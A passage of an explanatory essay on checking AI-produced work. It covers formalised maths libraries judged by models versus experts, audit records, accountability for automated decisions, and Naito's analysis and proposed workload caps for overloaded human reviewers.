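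The library contains 20 papers that Garg describes as fully formalised, but people have made little use of the review screen. For most of these papers, Lean has checked the proofs and model judges have checked the translations. Readers can see in the record whether a person or a model gave each approval.

Garg expects most users to rely on model judges because the users can't read Lean and won't want to spend the time. The paper gives the Lean definition of a decision method called Thompson sampling, and Garg says even its author can't easily tell whether the definition is right. Reviewers who read Lean also depend on definitions elsewhere in the library. A reviewer may confirm that a theorem is about convex functions without knowing whether the library defines "convex" correctly.

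Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did much more human checking in *M2F*. Their system translated 479 pages of textbooks and research papers into Lean. An expert compared every theorem used to test the system's proving ability with the original passage, looking for missing conditions, extra assumptions and changed conclusions. The team used models only to help decide what to look at, because a model reviewer may make the same mistake as the model that wrote the translation.

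All 875 proof targets passed the expert's check. This is surprisingly good, since careful reviewers of the *Annals* collection had missed mistakes in 22% of its statements, although textbook theorems are usually easier to translate. The team kept no separate record of the individual checks, so outsiders can't examine how the expert reached each decision. But the theorems link to their sources, so someone else could repeat the comparison.

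Garg's library has a good system of records but few human checks. Wang and colleagues did human checks without recording each one.

For an outside fact, the record also needs to name the source. An entry like "J. Ortiz phoned the client on 14 May, using the number in the customer database, and the client confirmed attending" shows how Ortiz checked, and an auditor could phone the same number. "Approved by J. Ortiz, 14 May" doesn't show whether Ortiz did more than reread the form.

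Liu and colleagues propose storing such checks so that other people can reuse them. Each entry would contain a claim, its evidence, where it applies and who validated it. This would be useful for something like a supplier's bank details, where one careful phone call could verify the details for many payments, until they change. It wouldn't save much work on dinners, since each one is a new fact.

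### Who answers for the result

People often say that a person must stay involved because somebody has to answer for the result. If a payment was improper or a medical record was wrong, the people affected need someone who can explain it and put it right. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on overloaded human review, uses this argument to respond to the suggestion that AI can verify AI. An AI verifier makes mistakes, so it needs verification too. An accountable person who approves work because an unverified AI verifier accepted it is certifying something nobody has reviewed.

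This shows that somebody must have good reason to trust the checker, but it doesn't show that a person must examine every answer. The head of a clinic can take responsibility for thousands of temperature readings without taking any of them, because a technician tests the thermometer. A company can similarly test an AI checker by auditing a random sample against outside records. Human reviewers make mistakes too, so they need the same kind of test.

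Instruments, payment records and company registers could therefore take over much of the checking. They are quick to consult and probably more reliable than a person's memory. Independent AI checks can also help, as they did with the *Annals* statements.

However, AI output is harder to test than a thermometer reading. Naito points out that someone reading a thermometer knows in advance that the result will be a temperature and what to compare it with. An AI's answer may mix facts, inferences, opinions and calculations, so a reviewer first has to work out which is which. An error rate measured on one mixture may not apply to another. Separate checkers can also make related mistakes. Eigner and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson as evidence that even independently written programs tend to do this.

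It is fair to hold someone accountable only if they can affect the outcome. Naito cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system without meaningful control over it. Jarmak advises assigning responsibility only where control exists, and distinguishes an effective review from one that records a rejection while the action goes ahead. If the expense system pays the $186 before the reviewer has reached the client, the reviewer can't prevent the payment by rejecting it.

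### When reviewers have too much to review

Reviewers with the power to stop an action still need time to examine it. Let V be the number of submissions in a period, L the time needed to review one properly, and C the total time reviewers have. Naito argues that review can be substantive only if

V × L ≤ C.

Above this limit, reviewers either skip some submissions or spend less time on each. They may keep approving work, but only as a formality.

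Naito cites evidence from patent offices that when promotions left examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid. Naito also reports that about one in 20 papers that passed peer review and were accepted at two computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. At the software company that doubled its output, the share of human reviews without a written comment rose from about 56% to 74%. This is only weak evidence that people were examining less, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say.

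Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long. Suppose the workload grows by 30% a year while capacity stays fixed. Doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only

ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years.

Halving the growth rate to 15% makes the time before overload almost 1.9 times as long. Naito proves more generally that a workload growing at a compound rate eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year.

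The mathematics is correct, but real workloads may not keep growing at a compound rate. Better tools might also let reviewers' capacity grow just as fast, so that they are never overloaded. Naito accepts this possibility but doubts that trained human reviewers can increase their capacity that quickly.

Naito proposes limiting how much work reaches reviewers without judging its quality. An AI that screened submissions for quality would introduce its own mistakes, and human screeners would use up the time that screening was meant to save. The proposal is for fields such as patents, court filings and peer review, where anyone may submit, errors can do serious harm, and no mechanical test can establish that a submission is correct. It has three parts.

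First, software estimates the workload from things it can count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. It divides each count by the usual number for the field to get xᵢ, and calculates

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where the weights w reflect how much each feature adds to review time. An ordinary application scores 1. If all the weights are 1, an application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 8. One with ten times the usual claims but very few pages and references scores 10, because being short in one respect doesn't cancel being long in another.

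Second, the institution fixes the total hours its reviewers spend, for instance 100 hours a week. Reviewers examine each submission to the required depth, and anything they don't reach waits until the next week.

Third, anyone who exceeds a limit on the score or the number of submissions has to spend some of their own time waiting, separately for each extra submission. They can't pay a fee instead, because a fee high enough to deter a wealthy company would exclude many other people. Applicants keep their original filing date while they wait.

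The fixed hours protect the quality of review but not its speed. If work keeps arriving faster than reviewers can handle it, the queue grows without limit. An hour's wait also burdens some people much more than others, and a company can pay many people to wait on its behalf.

Nobody has compared the score with actual review times. In Naito's simulations, which use assumed figures, the scheme delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. This advantage disappeared in most simulations if the scheme's effect on the workload wore off within about six years, which could happen if applicants used AI to rewrite submissions for a low score. Naito therefore presents the scheme as a way to gain time.

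The score also can't detect false statements. A short patent application that reports a fabricated experiment scores 1 and goes straight to the review queue. An examiner with enough time could ask for the laboratory records.
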